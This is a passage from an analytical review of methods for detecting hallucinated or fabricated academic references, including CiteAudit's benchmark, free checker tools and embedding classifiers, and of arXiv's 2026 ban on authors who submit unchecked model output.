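Other weights don't solve the problem. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gives 20 points for the authors, 20 for the year and up to 60 for the title. The title score is 60 multiplied by the overlap between the cited title and the one it is compared with (words in both divided by words in either). If an invented title and a real one have six words each and share four, they contain eight different words, so the invented title gets 60 × 4/8 = 30 points. With the right authors and year, the reference would get 70, which Naser classes as a probable match. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors and year would get 60 and count as hallucinated.

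A better rule is to establish whether the work exists before scoring the details, by finding a record with the same title and at least one other matching field. SourceVerify's labels were more reliable than one might expect from this arithmetic, since the service accepted no false references in the test against human judgement.

Smith and colleagues used the score to compare averages across models, where mistakes about individual references matter less. When they instead checked only whether the exact title exists, their formula for size and topic fitted about as well, explaining 60.4% of the variance compared with 59.9% for the score. This doesn't mean an editor can use either method, because an editor has to be right about each individual reference.

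### CiteAudit

For *CiteAudit*, Shi and colleagues built two sets of references to test checkers. They made the false references in the first set by altering genuine ones. They changed only the title in 1,000, only the authors in another 1,000, and the venue, year or identifier in 500. The second set has 467 false references they found in real manuscripts and other scholarly records. The first set also includes 3,586 genuine references, and the second includes 2,889.

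They compared their own system with GPTZero and several language models, which newer versions have since replaced.

| System | False references caught, altered set | Genuine references flagged, altered set | False references caught, real-world set | Genuine references flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s own | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
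| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

Claude caught nearly every altered reference, but only because it rejected almost every reference, genuine or not. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the first set but nearly half of those in the second. Shi and colleagues suspect that the commercial models often don't search when told to, and they could not see what evidence the models used.

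GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both sets, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that their alterations resemble natural errors. But it wrongly flagged genuine references almost three times as often in the second set. The genuine references in the first set came from clean BibTeX records, while those in the second had the missing details and odd formatting of real manuscripts. A test on clean references can therefore greatly understate how often a checker will flag genuine references in real manuscripts.

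The 1,000 references with altered titles are the closest thing to a large test of hybrids, since they keep their real authors, venue and year. Shi and colleagues give no separate results for them, but the totals set a lower limit on how many were caught. Their system missed 72 of the 2,500 altered references, so even if all 72 had false titles, it caught 928 of the 1,000. GPTZero missed 691 of the 2,500, so we can say only that it caught at least 309 of the 1,000.

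The high score is probably due in part to a strict rule for titles. A language model judges the search results and is instructed to reject a scholarly title if even one content word differs. It is also instructed not to accept a reference just because another paper's bibliography repeats it, which should stop most ghost references.

Other parts of the design are harder to reconcile with the result. Under the printed instructions, the judging model has no identifier to compare and can accept incomplete author lists. But some of the altered references have false identifiers and others have had authors removed, so a system that followed those instructions should have missed more than 72.

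The system also has a shortcut that could cause it to accept hybrids. It converts each reference to a vector, as Niimi did with Sentence-BERT, and compares it with references it has already verified. If the cosine similarity is above 0.92, the system accepts the new reference without another search. A hybrid that differs from a verified reference by a few words in the title might well pass, and Shi and colleagues report no test of this.

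### Five free checkers

*CiteAudit*'s creators designed both the system and the test. Badalova and Mayr, who had no checker of their own to promote, tried five public tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified all the references by hand and judged 33 to be problematic. Two of the tools, RefChecker from Russinovich and colleagues and HalluCiteChecker from Sakai and colleagues, come from groups whose surveys of conference papers appeared earlier.

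| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

For four of the tools, about half the flagged references were problematic. HalRef did no better than chance, flagging 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the genuine ones. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the layout of the ACL conferences, which may partly explain this result.

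Many failures began before the tools compared anything. The tools misread references in PDFs and were sensitive to small differences in BibTeX formatting. Some relied on extra software that users had to install and configure correctly. HalluCiteChecker can't confirm a paper from a medical journal because it searches local copies of three databases, all mainly for computer science and neighbouring fields. Limits on database requests also affected the results.

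The trial is small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references. Badalova and Mayr also used "problematic" broadly, to include wrong DOIs and mistakes about whether a paper had appeared, so the totals don't show how many hybrids each tool caught. Badalova and Mayr advise checking every flag by hand.

*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (Spinellis, 2026) proposes avoiding parsing by having authors embed in each paper the official record for every reference with a DOI, taken from the agency that registered the DOI. A program could then compare each embedded record with the agency's copy and with the text that readers see. References without a DOI would still need a manual check, but an editor would know at once how many there were.

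### Judging a reference by its wording

All these tools depend on databases. Naser tried to do without databases by training a classifier on the text of the references alone. He extracted 27 simple features from each of 69,557 references written by ten language models, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and the presence of a DOI. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.876. When it was trained on references from nine models and tested on those from the tenth, the average AUC fell to 0.834, with results from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

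The classifier picks up features that don't establish whether a work exists. References that Naser's search had verified were slightly older, listed more authors, and included "et al." 22% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest. The Paolone reference, with its nine real authors, would probably look genuine to the classifier, while a correct reference to a short paper by one author might look false.

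The labels are also unreliable. Naser labeled a reference hallucinated if its best match scored below 80 points, but 58.3% of these references scored between 65 and 79. When GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 references in that range, it classified 71 as real. More than half of the "hallucinated" references therefore probably pointed to real papers, perhaps with some wrong details. The AUC mostly measures how well the classifier predicts whether a reference will closely match a database record.

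Such a classifier could help decide which references to look up first, but it can't identify a hybrid, because a good hybrid has the same surface features as a genuine reference. The probes described earlier use more information, but they need the model's internal states, which an editor with a finished manuscript doesn't have.

### Agreement between models

Naser also looked at how often different models gave the same reference. Of the titles that only one of the ten models produced, 16.5% matched a database record. The share rose to 87.4% for titles that two models produced and 95.6% for titles from three or more. When one model was given the same request three times, 28.6% of the titles that appeared in only one run matched a record, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two.

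Well-known papers probably leave a strong enough trace in training for several models to recall them, while invented titles vary. The 43 citations to a nonexistent work by Williamson and Piattoeva fit this explanation, since they included at least 30 different versions. Most hybrids, which combine real authors and journals with invented titles, would fail a test of whether several models give the same reference, even if the models agreed on the authors.

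Some invented references would pass a test of whether models agree on a title. Three of the Williamson and Piattoeva references were identical, and several models could independently produce an invented title made of obvious words. Models from the same family also tend to agree. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, whereas most pairs shared 15% to 25%, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence. The test compares only titles, so it accepts a corrupted reference with the wrong authors.

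Lack of agreement between models is weak evidence that a reference is fake, because a real but obscure paper is the kind that only one model would name. The 16.5% figure is probably too low, because Naser's strict cut-off rejected many real papers. The method suits someone who is asking chatbots for references, but not an editor with a manuscript, who doesn't know what the author asked and can't repeat the request.

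### Whole lists instead of single references

Mobini, Holst and colleagues (*Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, 2026) tested whether a computer can tell a reference list chosen by a model from one chosen by researchers. They gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and other details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references for each. They drew each list as a network of papers that cite one another. The computer could identify GPT-4o's lists from the pattern of links alone with only 61% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%.

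The papers' titles and abstracts were more informative. Mobini and colleagues turned them into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning. A standard classifier using these embeddings was about 83% accurate, and a neural network that combined them with the links was 93% accurate. The standard classifier's accuracy was about 77% on lists from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This method can't identify hybrid references, and the experiment contained none, because the researchers matched every suggestion to a database before the test and kept only those that existed. The classifier recognises the kinds of papers a model tends to suggest, so it could flag a list in which every reference is genuine. An editor might use it to choose which manuscripts to check more closely, but it can't show which references are false.

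### What a flag justifies

In May 2026 arXiv began to penalize false references. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model had written. Hallucinated references are one example of such evidence. After the ban, Tay explains, authors can post a further paper on arXiv only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Dietterich set out the rule in posts on X and an interview with *Nature*, rather than on a formal policy page.

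There are two arguments for the ban. Research Information quotes Dietterich as saying that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however they produced the text. And if the authors plainly didn't check the model's output, readers can't trust anything else in the paper, according to *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*. Particle.news reports that authors can appeal, and that a moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it before the penalty applies, so a flag from a program isn't enough.

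Those safeguards take time that moderators may not have. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, along with almost 9,000 support requests. At 40 references per paper, moderators would have about 1.6 million references to check that month. A checker that wrongly flagged 5.2% of genuine references, as *CiteAudit*'s system did in its real-world test, would produce more than 80,000 false alarms. On 1 October arXiv limited how often authors can submit, partly to gain time to improve its moderation tools.

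Some people would go further than a ban and treat a false reference as research misconduct. US federal rules count fabrication of data as misconduct if a researcher commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. References might qualify as data in a review article or a study of citation patterns, where the findings depend on them. An author who used a chatbot to produce them and never checked the output could be called reckless. The argument is much weaker for a reference in the introduction to a laboratory study, which provides background and not data. Bauchner and Rivara, the former editors who want every affected paper retracted, do not distinguish between these cases.

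Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks such penalties are out of proportion. In Grove (2026), *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, he compares a hallucinated reference to driving 3 miles an hour over the speed limit. He says people should think less of the author, but that such a reference doesn't make the author a failed or deceptive scholar. A colleague of Spinellis similarly likened false references to typing errors that don't change a paper's conclusions. That may be true of a decorative reference, but not of one that supplies the only evidence for a claim.

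A more practical objection is that many flagged references are real. İlter examined 326 references that the program could not clear.

| Verdict | References |
|---|---|
| Real work, found under the cited title or a later one | 189 |
| Web page, report, thesis or similar source | 79 |
| Real work missing from the databases | 19 |
| Real work with a damaged entry | 18 |
| Fabricated | 13 |
| Real work with an altered title or author | 4 |
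| Unresolved | 4 |

Only 4% were fabricated. Wrong identifiers were also a poor sign of fabrication. In 30 other references, the DOI or arXiv number led to a different work, but the cited paper existed. Two more had codes from the Association for Computing Machinery's website that look like DOIs but that nobody registered.

Tay found the same pattern on a smaller scale after running 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. The checker flagged seven as highly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had changed title between versions, and one was missing a word from its title, which read "Unseen" instead of "Cite Unseen".

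A flag therefore justifies a search by hand and, if that fails, a question to the author. Stronger action needs positive evidence that the work doesn't exist, such as its absence from the cited journal's own table of contents or a denial from the named author, not just an empty search result.

Proof that a work doesn't exist meets only part of arXiv's test. The rule concerns unchecked output from a language model, and you can't tell from a reference alone whether a model wrote it. Authors who garbled a real reference by hand could face the same accusation, so the right to appeal matters.
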